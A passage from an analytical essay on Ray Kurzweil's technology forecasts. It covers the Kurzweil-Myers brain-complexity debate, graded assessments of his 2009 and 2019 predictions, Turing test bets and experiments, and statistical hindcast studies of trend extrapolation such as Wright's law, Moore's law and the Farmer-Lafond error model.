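The hardware would also need software, and the 2010 exchange between Kurzweil and Myers was about how complicated that software must be. According to the press report that started it, Kurzweil reasoned that the genome's three billion base pairs hold six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. By his estimate, this compresses to 50 million bytes because much of it is repetitive, and about half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code. He also reportedly expected engineers to reverse engineer the brain within a decade.

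In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers objected that the genome does not contain the brain's design. His example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes. RHEB helps regulate cell growth by interacting with other proteins, and biologists discovered this by experiment, not by reading the sequence. Anyone who started from the genome would have to simulate the whole of development to get a brain. Myers predicted that in 2020 it would still be impossible to feed an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get a complete description of its functions. He was right, although by then the program AlphaFold had largely solved the problem of predicting a single protein's shape, which he called an essential first step.

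Kurzweil replied that the report had misrepresented him. He said his timeline was two decades and that he had not proposed to reverse engineer the brain from the genome. He claimed only that the information in the genome limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with its environment. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, answered that the amount of information that starts a process doesn't limit how complex the process becomes. He wrote that the size of the operating systems and games that run on an Intel processor can't be determined by counting its transistors.

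The processor example doesn't address Kurzweil's point, because people write the games and load them onto the processor. If a program and its inputs fully determine a result, they completely describe it, however elaborate it looks. For example, a few lines of code can print a billion digits of pi.

But a brain has inputs throughout its development. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* argues that no brain exists before it interacts with its environment, and that the visual cortex, for example, needs visual stimulation to organise itself. Kurzweil's limit also leaves out the cell and the chemistry that turn a genome into an organism. And a short description may be hard to find. Someone who saw only the billion digits might never work out the few lines that produced them.

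A rough calculation partly supports both Myers and Kurzweil. Naming one neuron out of 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a list of 10^14 connections would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, some 600,000 times as many as the genome holds. Myers was therefore right that the genome can't be a wiring diagram. It must hold much more compact rules, as Kurzweil thought, and development and experience must determine the rest of the wiring. Moravec had similarly contrasted humans with insects, whose genomes are large enough to specify every connection among their hundred thousand neurons.

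Kurzweil added that the brain repeats its parts, with a module of four types of neurons occurring about ten billion times in the cerebellum. Myers replied that cells of the same type still differ in shape and connections, and that these differences matter. They do matter, but a programmer doesn't have to code them all by hand if the system can learn them.

None of this gives a date for reverse engineering the brain. Myers's best objection is that Kurzweil never measured how much scientists know about the brain, how much they need to know, or how fast they are learning it. According to AI Impacts' summary, Kurzweil's 2005 book reported that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were doubling every year, but those figures measure data rather than how well scientists understand the brain.

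### What computing power does for software

Three claims are easy to confuse: that enough hardware alone would produce intelligence, that someone must reverse engineer the brain, and that better hardware makes better software possible.

Computing power alone is not enough to produce intelligence, and Kurzweil never said it was. By 2013 the fastest supercomputer exceeded 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate at the time for a human brain, but nobody had a program that would make it think like a person. The AI pioneer John McCarthy went to the other extreme. Moravec, whom he advised in the early 1970s, recalls that McCarthy believed the computers of the day were already fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

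In the Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI*, Kurzweil argued that we need to reverse engineer the brain to understand the principles of human intelligence. This claim has fared worst. Paul Allen had allowed for another route, which AI Impacts describes as creating something equivalent to a brain from scratch, and the builders of large neural networks came closer to that. They took a basic idea from biology for their artificial neurons but didn't copy the circuits of the cortex. They wrote a fairly short program and trained it on enormous amounts of text, which set the strengths of its billions of connections. Much of what Myers and Allen wrote about the difficulty of neuroscience may be correct, but that difficulty doesn't prevent progress in AI that doesn't depend on neuroscience.

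The best-supported claim is that better hardware makes software progress possible. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) describes a stall in AI from 1960 to 1990. Computers became much cheaper, but each project's budget shrank just as fast. Projects went from using $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, so a typical AI program had about a million instructions per second throughout. After 1990, the available computing power rose more than a hundredfold in a few years, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars. Computer chess, which had access to better machines during the stall, improved steadily. This progress needed a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine.

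Neural networks followed the same course on a larger scale. Dettmers (2015) points out that sound ideas from the 1990s were unworkable on the slow computers of the time, and that progress was rapid once researchers could use graphics processors. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, whose basic design dated from the 1980s, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin after training on two graphics cards made for gamers.

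Moravec also foresaw that companies would have large computers at a factory learn from huge sets of examples, and then copy the results into many cheaper machines. But he thought AI would have to wait for cheap hardware, because nobody would dedicate a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one human when millions of humans were available. AI didn't have to wait, because a company that copies a trained system, as he described, can spread the cost of training over all the copies.

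The amount of computing that $1,000 buys is a poor guide to AI progress because companies also greatly increased their spending. According to Epoch AI, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, about sixteenfold, while performance per dollar rose two and a half times. Companies were therefore buying about forty times as much computing per quarter. That is just over five doublings, of which about four came from higher spending and only the rest from the price-performance gains that Kurzweil's curve tracks.

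Researchers have also tried to separate the effect of computing power from that of better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. But it attributed most of the recent gains in performance to more computing power and the rest to better algorithms. The split is uncertain, with estimates of computing power's share ranging from 60 to 95 percent.

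The split may not even be well defined. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, tested the main innovations of that period on small models and could account for less than a hundredfold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Most of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with computing power. On the computers of 2012, it would have been only a modest improvement. More computing power thus made the transformer more valuable, but someone still had to invent it, and the price of computing doesn't show when such inventions will happen.

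## Kurzweil's forecasting record

Kurzweil has made dated predictions about much more than human-level AI. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019 and 2029 in short statements about computers, schools, business, war and medicine. Now that 2009 and 2019 have passed, several people have compared the statements with what happened. Their estimates of his success rate for 2009 range from 30 to 86 percent.

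### One year, several scores

The highest score for Kurzweil's predictions is his own. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) discussed the evidence for each of his 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent. By "essentially correct" he meant predictions that had not come true by the end of 2009 but probably would within a year or two. He thought this fair because the book set its predictions by decade, and because his critics usually accused him of being wrong by decades or centuries.

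Kurzweil didn't keep strictly to that meaning. He predicted that the average household would have more than a hundred computers, most of them inside appliances. The estimates he cites are about 30 in the average home and 30 or more in a car, which makes 60 or 70 for a household with one car. He graded this prediction "essentially correct" too, although that total is at least 30 percent below what he predicted.

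People have repeated the 86 percent figure for years. Dan Luu's *futurist predictions* (2022), a review of well-known futurists' methods and accuracy, quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who presented the 147 predictions as those Kurzweil had made since the 1990s. In fact, they all come from one book and concern a single year. According to the headline of Diamandis's article, Kurzweil expected the Singularity by 2029, but that is his date for human-level AI.

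For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the book's text about 2009 into 172 statements and had volunteers mark each as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. According to *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, he recruited them on Reddit and on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Eighteen people signed up and nine graded statements. Each had a different random order to follow, so those who stopped early had not all graded the same statements. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, scored the predictions separately.

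In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, again with volunteers. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports the results.

| Assessment | Predictions for | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 147 predictions | 2009 | 86% correct or essentially correct | 2%, with another 12% partially correct |
| Armstrong alone, 10 random statements | 2009 | 5 of 10, at least to some extent | 4 of 10 |
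| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% true or weakly true | 46% false or weakly false |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% true or weakly true | 57% false or weakly false |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | A minority | More than half strongly wrong |

Armstrong thought an even split between right and wrong was pretty good for ten-year predictions, and he called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions, for 2019, did considerably worse. Before giving those results, Armstrong asked readers to guess whether a longer period would let the trends overcome the noise or leave more ways to go wrong. If steady trends drove the predictions, one might expect the noise to matter less over twenty years than over ten.

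Kurzweil and Armstrong's volunteers disagreed mostly about predictions for 2009 that he considered simply correct. The "essentially correct" category accounts for little of the disagreement, because without it he would still have rated 78 percent of the predictions correct, nearly twice the volunteers' figure.

Both the volunteers and Kurzweil could be biased. In the discussion under *Assessing Kurzweil*, one reader suggested that the volunteers might not know how far some technologies had spread, while Kurzweil might believe they had spread further than they had. Another thought that Kurzweil called a technology "common" if it was on sale, however few people bought it. Some statements were also hard to interpret. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, a volunteer could not work out what statement 85 claimed, because it begins "The issue is complicated by" and goes on to employees'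 learning, but "the issue" was in an earlier sentence.

### Six predictions and their verdicts

Kurzweil correctly predicted in the book that telephone communication would be primarily wireless in 2009. He cites the International Telecommunication Union's estimate that 67 percent of the world's people used mobile phones that year and 17.8 percent used fixed lines, so the prediction holds under any definition of "primarily". But this was one of the easier predictions, because mobile users had already overtaken fixed-line users worldwide in 2002, three years after the book came out.

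Kurzweil was clearly wrong in predicting that, on long journeys, a car's computer would lock on to control sensors in an intelligent highway so that the driver could relax. He graded this "Wrong (about ten years off)", and mentioned that Google's self-driving cars had covered more than 140,000 miles. Highways that steer cars have not been built. Driverless taxis now let passengers relax in several cities, but they use ordinary roads and sensors in the car.

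The next sentence in the book adds that local roads are still predominantly conventional. Kurzweil counted the two sentences as one wrong prediction. Armstrong's list separated them, and a volunteer who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* marked the first false and the second true. The same failed idea therefore scored zero out of one on Kurzweil's list and one out of two on Armstrong's.

Kurzweil's supercomputer prediction came true, but late. He expected a top machine to perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second (20 petaflops) by 2009, which was then his estimate for a human brain. The fastest machine at the end of that year, the American Jaguar, reached 1.76 petaflops. Kurzweil graded the prediction "essentially correct" because IBM was building a 20-petaflop machine for 2012. IBM delivered it on time, but 20 petaflops was its theoretical peak. China's Tianhe-2 was the first to sustain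 that speed on the standard benchmark, in 2013.

One critic had called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil said he was off by a few years. Both were describing the same error. Supercomputers were doubling in speed about once a year, so a machine eleven times slower than predicted was three or four years behind. That is small compared with the history of computing, but it is more than a third of the ten years between the book and the predicted date.

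Kurzweil graded the prediction "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct by counting phones, tablets, music players, cameras and game consoles as portable computers. If the term means laptops, the prediction is false. He argued that the full passage supports his reading because it describes devices that make phone calls, access the Web, monitor the body and give directions. That description supports counting smartphones, but few music players or cameras in 2009 could do any of those things.

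Kurzweil's 2005 TED talk raises the same difficulty. Marcott reports in *Prediction* that Kurzweil said computers would be so small by 2010 that they would disappear. They still haven't literally disappeared, but IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* argues that on a loose reading they already had when he spoke, since many in his audience were probably carrying smartphones or pocket organisers.

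Kurzweil predicted that speech-translating telephones would be commonly used for many pairs of languages, and he later graded this "essentially correct". His best example was Jibbigo, an iPhone app that translated between English and Spanish and went on sale in October 2009, with more languages following in 2010. He had separately predicted that listening machines that translate speech in real time would be commonly used. He explained that this meant a translating telephone, cited Jibbigo again, and graded it "correct". He graded one technology twice on much the same evidence, and neither grade fits an app that had been on sale for under three months by the end of 2009.

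The last example is Kurzweil's prediction that at least half of all transactions would take place online. He graded it correct because banks and traders exchange trillions of dollars' worth of currency a day electronically. The prediction was correct by value but far off for what people buy, since online shops had about 4 percent of American retail sales in 2009. In the same passage, he assumed that currency trading would grow by 60 percent between 2007 and 2010, but it grew by about 20 percent.

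### What a hit rate leaves out

One of Armstrong's volunteers complained that several of the statements he had to mark as true seemed obvious. His examples included the statements that nanoengineering was not yet practical and that China had become a powerful economic player. But he admitted they might seem obvious only because he knew the outcome. Another reader defended the prediction about China on the grounds that the country could have stagnated as Japan did.

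Probabilities, stated in advance, would settle how much credit each prediction deserves. Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability p, and let o be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since the 1950s, is

(p − o)²,

and lower is better. To measure skill, compare the forecaster's score with that of an informed person at the time. If everybody gave conventional local roads a 95 percent chance and Kurzweil gave them 99 percent, his score would be better by 0.0024. If everybody gave translating telephones 10 percent and he gave them 80 percent, a success would put him ahead by 0.77. One surprising hit is then worth about 320 obvious ones. A failure would cost him 0.63, so bold predictions don't pay unless enough of them come true. A hit rate counts all of these as one each.

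Kurzweil gave no probabilities in 1999, so the fact that 42 percent of his predictions came true doesn't show how well he judged his own uncertainty. If he was 90 percent sure of every prediction, his average Brier score would be 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 he would get by assigning 50 percent to each. If he thought each was 40 percent likely, he judged his uncertainty almost perfectly. The confident tone of his review suggests that he was much closer to 90 percent.

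Many of the predictions are also correlated. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* gave the extreme case of someone who makes 1,000 predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, nearly all of which will be right or wrong together. Kurzweil's list has a real example in four of his predictions for 2009: that blind people would have palm-sized machines that read print, that these would also read electronic documents, that navigation devices would help blind people find their way, and that users could talk to such systems. He graded all four correct, and his main evidence each time was the K-NFB Reader Mobile, which his own company made. He deserves credit as an inventor, but these four predictions are weak evidence of how well he foresees what others will do.

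Statisticians have a formula for how much such overlap matters. If n predictions have an average correlation ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 147 predictions and a correlation of only 0.1, that is between nine and ten. Nobody has measured the correlation for Kurzweil's list, but at that level even a perfectly fair grading would leave a wide margin of error around his success rate.

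A score is also hard to judge without others to compare it with. Armstrong wrote that even 30 percent was much better than chance, because the predictions were more specific than a coin toss. When a reader asked what the chance rate was, the answer was that there was no decent way to establish one. The closest comparisons are in *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, a blog post by the futurist Andy Hines, who graded forecasts that he and others had made in the 1990s about 2025. He found 66 percent correct and 22 percent essentially correct. He also cites a similar exercise by Ed Cornish, a former president of the World Future Society, that reported 67 percent. Hines's total of 88 percent is almost the same as Kurzweil's, and it seems likelier that both graded themselves generously than that both were excellent forecasters.

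Luu's review also compares Kurzweil with Microsoft's early leaders. Luu found their dates too vague to score, but thought the leaders were uncannily accurate about the general future and about which technologies would matter. He attributes this to their deep knowledge of the field and long discussions with others who knew it well. This skill is different from Kurzweil's and more useful for some purposes, but it doesn't produce a date for human-level AI.

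In a fair test, the forecaster would fix a list of predictions in advance, each with a probability, a deadline and a measurable criterion. Someone else would group the predictions that depend on one another. Judges would grade them mixed in with other people's predictions, without knowing who made which, and the results would be compared with those of well-informed contemporaries and of a simple rule such as "nothing changes". It is too late to run this test on Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, though one reader of Armstrong's post described something close to the comparison with contemporaries. He remembered reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in high school and noting in the margins which predictions he agreed with. A few hundred copies annotated this way would make an excellent baseline, although the comparison would not account for Kurzweil having come up with the predictions.

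### Computing, habits and health

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies and proposes classifying predictions before judging them. This approach is fair to Kurzweil because his law covers the price and capacity of information technology, and he says that other matters, such as which company or technical standard will win, remain unpredictable.

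Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power have held up best over ten years. He expected a $1,000 personal computer to perform about a trillion calculations per second in 2009. He allowed $400 for the machine and up to $600 for a graphics card, and found a card that reached two trillion for about $500. That figure is a theoretical peak that most owners never came near, but the prediction was specific and it came true. The supercomputer he predicted arrived three or four years late. His later forecast of 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 by 2023 had still not come true in 2026. Errors like these would result if computing power kept growing exponentially but he assumed its doubling time would keep shrinking.

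Forecasts about how people would use computers have failed in ways that more computing power may not fix. The book predicted that people would create most text by dictation in 2009. Kurzweil graded this "partially correct" because a good dictation app had become popular in December of that year, though he conceded that people did not dictate most text. Speech recognition has since become cheap and very accurate, yet people still type most of what they write. The prediction failed because of habit and convenience, which trends in calculations per dollar do not describe.

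The economic predictions depended even less on the technology. Kurzweil predicted ten years of continuous expansion up to 2009, "despite occasional corrections", and graded that correct although those years included the worst recession since the 1930s. His own table shows American output growing in every year of the decade until 2009, when it fell by 2.4 percent. In a *Forbes* review, Alex Knapp found most of the 2009 predictions wrong. The New Atlantis discusses his review and singles out the prediction that falling prices would spread from computers to the rest of the economy. American consumer prices rose by nearly 30 percent between 1999 and 2009.

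Kurzweil predicted that bioengineered treatments would have reduced the toll from cancer and heart disease. American deaths from heart disease fell from 259.9 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 211.0 in 2006, and deaths from cancer fell from 200.7 to 178.2 by 2007. He graded the prediction correct, but he credits much of the improvement to better imaging and to drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure, only some of which he calls early examples of bioengineering. He also notes that deaths from major cardiovascular diseases had been falling since 1950, so someone could have predicted the further fall in those deaths by extending the trend, without considering bioengineering.

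Life expectancy is a cleaner test because it is a single number. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. American life expectancy was about 77 in 2001, 78.7 in 2011 and 79 in 2024, a gain of two years in twenty-three. In his 2024 book, he expects the most diligent people to start gaining a year of life expectancy per year around 2030. He argues that medicine has only now become an information technology. He said much the same in 2010, citing the genome.

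Some of his long-range predictions about software went better than this pattern suggests. In the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a reader who had graded the 2009 predictions looked through those for 2019 and thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. Chips made of carbon nanotubes were still far off, but glasses that caption speech and apps that translate conversation had arrived, mostly in the last few years before the deadline, and neural networks were in wide use. The reader doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted these by extrapolating from the translation and speech programs of the time. If so, some of Kurzweil's best predictions relied on his judgement as an engineer about what cheap computing would make possible, as well as on the curve.

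### The forecast for 2029

Kurzweil's best-known prediction, as worded in his 2010 review, is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. That prediction is still open. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he was a little more guarded, predicting that computers in 2029 would routinely pass apparently valid forms of the test while people still argued over whether machine intelligence equals human intelligence in all its diversity.

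In 2002 Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, made the first bet on a website for long-term wagers run by the Long Now Foundation. Unlike in 1999, Kurzweil accepted a definition and a deadline. The stake is $20,000, which Kurzweil says will go, with interest, to a foundation the winner chooses. Kapor argued that a machine without a body or emotions could not imitate a person under close questioning.

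Under the rules they negotiated, three judges each interview one computer and three humans by text. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The judges then say whether they think each candidate is human and rank the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three humans.

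If each judge independently has a probability p of being convinced, the chance of convincing at least two is

3p² − 2p³.

This probability is 50 percent when p is one half but only 10 percent when p is one fifth, so an occasional lucky conversation is unlikely to win the bet.

Kurzweil has prepared a defence in case he loses his bet with Kapor. In his film *The Singularity Is Near*, a computer-generated character named Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil concedes that Kapor would then win the money, but claims that his vision of the future would be "essentially correct", since Kapor implies that he is wrong by centuries. This is a reasonable reply to Kapor, because a four-year error in a forecast made thirty years ahead would be very good. But someone who defends a law by citing the dates it predicts should also say how late an event can be before it counts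 against the law.

Machines have already passed shorter tests. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 10 of 30 judges in five-minute conversations, and its promoters announced that it had passed. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, have since run better experiments. In a 2024 test with 500 participants, interrogators chatted for five minutes with either a person or a program. They judged real people to be human 67 percent of the time, GPT-4 54 percent, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 22 percent.

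Their next experiment, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), was closer to the game that Alan Turing described in 1950. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The 284 participants were students and paid online workers. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy young person who knew Internet slang, interrogators picked it over the real human in 73 percent of its games, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without that role, they picked it in 36 percent.

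The result easily meets the standard from Turing's 1950 prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. It doesn't meet the standard of Kapor's bet, in which each interview is 24 times as long and the judges can prepare questions that machines are known to fail. The 2014 announcement closely fits the prediction in Kurzweil's book that by 2019 there would be widespread reports of computers passing the test, in versions that knowledgeable observers would not accept.

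The gap between 73 and 36 percent shows why passing a Turing test is different from matching humans at everything. The model had the same knowledge and reasoning ability in both cases, but in one it was better disguised as a human. As Kurzweil notes in his 2024 book, a system that answered every question instantly and correctly would fail unless it pretended to know less. A machine could also pass through conversation alone and still be unable to repair a boiler or run a research project for a year. A two-hour interview with experts comes closer to testing general ability, because they can set problems and ask for explanations, but it can't test work that takes longer.

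Current forecasts also use different definitions, and the predicted dates depend on the definition. Metaculus, a website where people submit and update forecasts, has a question about "weakly general AI", which requires one system to pass a modest Turing test, do well on school mathematics and a reading test, and learn an old video game. Its question about the "first general AI system" requires a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, and the system must also assemble a complicated model car. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments). Its definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and includes no Turing test.

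| Forecast | What must happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's bet | Pass the 24-hour Turing test | By the end of 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Outperform top professionals in non-physical work | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

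The institute's dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, to which the median participant gave an 80 percent chance. Without that assumption, the chance of arrival reaches 50 percent only when the chance under the assumption reaches 62.5 percent, which is later than 2050. However, the institute has also reported that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results.

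Kurzweil's date for the Turing test is close to what Metaculus forecasters expect for comparable conversations, and perhaps slightly early. The site's 2032 date is for completing both the interview and the model car task, so machines could pass the interview alone sooner. If he means that machines will match people at everything by 2029, he is about two decades ahead of the institute's experts, though their forecasts have moved closer to his. In AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, the date by which machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people fell from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

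## How well trend extrapolation does when tested

We can't tell from Kurzweil's record whether extrapolation works, because he combines it with an engineer's judgement and many of his predictions are right or wrong together. Researchers can test extrapolation by itself with a hindcast. They take a long series of prices, set aside everything after, say, 1980, fit a rule to the earlier years and compare its forecasts with the later prices. Then they repeat the exercise from 1981, 1982 and every later year. They score the rule only on years that weren't used to fit it, so a good fit to the past doesn't improve its score. The scoring also doesn't require anyone to judge whether a prediction was "essentially correct".

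### Six rules and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used hindcasts to compare six rules for how technologies get cheaper. They collected the inflation-adjusted unit cost and annual production of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. Each series covers 10 to 39 years.

Two of the rules matter most here. Moore's law, in the general form that applies to any technology, makes the cost y fall by a fixed percentage a year:

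y = Be^(−mt).

Wright's law dates from a 1936 paper on the cost of building aeroplanes, and it replaces time with experience. If x is the total number of units ever made, then

y = Bx^(−w),

so every doubling of x cuts the cost by the same share, 1 − 2^(−w). A third rule uses only the current year's production, on the theory that large factories make things more cheaply. The other three are variations and combinations of these.

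One rule, which combined time and total production, fit past costs well but made large, erratic errors when forecasting future costs, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it. They compared the remaining five rules using 37,745 forecast errors. Wright's law performed best, with Moore's law close behind.

The errors grew steadily with the number of years ahead, τ. If e is the error in the logarithm of cost, its typical size follows

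√|e| = a + bτ,

where a is between 0.16 and 0.19 and b between 0.024 and 0.028, depending on the rule. With logarithms to base 10, a typical forecast is therefore wrong by a factor of about 1.2 after five years, 1.5 after ten and 2.8 after twenty. Technologies differed from one another in predictability about ten times as much as the rules did. To judge a forecast, it is more useful to know how steady that technology has been than to know which law the forecaster used.

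### Time or experience?

Moore's law and Wright's law perform almost equally well because production has usually grown exponentially. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that substituting exponential production, x = Ae^(gt), into Wright's law gives a cost that falls exponentially with time at the rate m = wg, which is Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues compared w with m/g for every technology and found that the two nearly always agreed.

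Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, report that solar energy production grew by 44 percent a year for thirty years, while its cost fell by roughly 10 percent a year. These rates give a Wright's law exponent of w = 0.105/0.365 = 0.29, so each doubling of production cuts the cost by about 18 percent. If total production later grew by only 20 percent a year, the cost after twenty years would be 12 percent of its starting level under Moore's law, which keeps the decline at 10 percent a year, and 35 percent under Wright's law, which slows it to 5 percent.

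The two laws give different forecasts only when production departs from exponential growth, which hardly ever happens in the data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared them again with a better statistical model and found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. The two laws' errors also tended to have the same sign and a similar size, so averaging their forecasts does little to reduce the error.

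The distinction matters for Kurzweil because his formula for progress in computing depends only on the calendar year. The hindcasts support such forecasts as long as people keep buying exponentially more of the product. They don't show how accurate the forecasts are when growth in demand slows.

### A trend with random shocks

A forecast is of limited use without a range. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one from a simple model, a random walk with drift. With p for cost,

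log p(t) = log p(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the average yearly change, the drift, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K, the volatility. An ordinary trend line treats an unusually cheap year as a blip, after which the cost returns to the line. In a random walk the next year starts from wherever the cost has got to, so shocks accumulate.

The forecast starts from the latest cost and continues at the average rate of the last m yearly changes. If the shocks are independent, the variance of its error τ years ahead is

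K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true rate of progress. The second comes from having to estimate that rate from only m changes. It grows with the square of τ because the error from a wrong rate builds up every year. The two terms are equal when someone forecasts as far ahead as the data reach back.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making each forecast from only six years of data (m = 5). They had 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with τ as the formula requires, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Shocks tend to persist, with a fast year more likely to follow another fast year. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter θ for this, which changes the variance to

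K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)].

With θ = 0.63, the model matched the size of the forecast errors across nearly the whole twenty years, but the researchers chose that value to produce the match. When they estimated θ from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25, which makes the predicted errors too small. Still, matching the errors at so many horizons with a single value is impressive for such a simple model.

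The table applies both formulas to something that costs $100 today. It uses Farmer and Lafond's figures for solar panels: a drift of −0.10 (a fall of roughly 10 percent a year), a volatility of 0.15, and 33 past yearly changes.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, persistent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $61 | $30 to $123 | $24 to $153 |
| 20 | $14 | $2.60 to $72 | $1.40 to $130 |

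With persistent shocks, the top of the twenty-year range is more than ninety times the bottom. But the direction of change is more certain after twenty years than after five, because the drift has had more time to accumulate. The chance that the product will cost more than it does today is about 14 percent after five years and 4 percent after twenty.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels, which starts from $0.82 per watt in 2013, can now be checked against later prices. For 2024, their formula gives a central value of $0.27 in 2013 dollars and a 95 percent range from $0.06 to $1.24. Chinese panels, the cheapest on the market, sold for about $0.10 per watt that year, or roughly $0.08 in 2013 dollars. That price is within the range, though the range was wide enough to make this a fairly easy test, and the central forecast was more than three times too high.

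### How many years is an error worth?

When a technology's price falls quickly, a forecast can miss the price by a large factor but the date by only a few years. The price of transistors had a drift of −0.50, which halves it about every seventeen months, and a volatility of 0.24. A forecast made twenty years ahead from the 37 recorded changes could be wrong by a factor of about 35 in either direction, which is only about seven years of progress at that rate. For solar panels, the range in the table corresponds to more than twenty years in either direction.

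This supports part of Kurzweil's defence, since a fast trend does make up for mistakes about quantity. A ten-year forecast for transistors has an error range of about four and a half years either way. The supercomputer he predicted arrived three or four years late on a ten-year forecast, which would fall within that range.

However, volatility rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement among the 53 technologies. DNA sequencing, whose cost fell fastest (57 percent a year), was also by far the most volatile. The tests also stop at twenty years ahead, while Kurzweil's 2005 forecast for 2045 covers forty. If the formula still held over forty years, the range for transistors would be about twelve years either way, but nobody has tested it that far ahead on more than a handful of technologies.

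### Trend models and experts on energy

Instead of extrapolating a trend, forecasters can ask experts in the technology. Energy is the best field for comparing the two methods, because governments have paid for many forecasts of what solar power, wind and batteries will cost.

Way and colleagues looked at 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, produced by nine teams that model the energy system and the climate. The average projection was a fall of 2.6 percent a year, and none reached 6 percent, but the cost actually fell by 15 percent a year. Over the decade, that adds up to a fall of 80 percent, compared with 23 percent for the average projection and less than 46 percent for the highest. A forecast published in 2010 using Wright's law was far more accurate.

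Modellers call such figures projections because they depend on assumptions about policy, so a miss isn't quite the same as a failed prediction. But many modellers also set a floor below which the cost of solar power could never fall, and actual costs fell below one floor after another. Modis's ceilings failed in the same way. In both cases, the models included a limit before the data showed any sign of one.

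Meng and colleagues (2021) ran a fairer test in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019 with two sets of earlier forecasts. One set came from expert elicitation, in which researchers ask experts for a range as well as a best guess. The other came from Moore's law and Wright's law, fitted only to data available at the time. The trend models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included those costs much more often. The experts' ranges also tended to be narrower. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier reviews that also found experts were often seriously overconfident.

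Both methods underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that governments and markets had changed the whole energy sector in ways that earlier trends could not reflect. Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, had found that progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years. The hindcasts therefore give no general reason to adjust a trend up or down.

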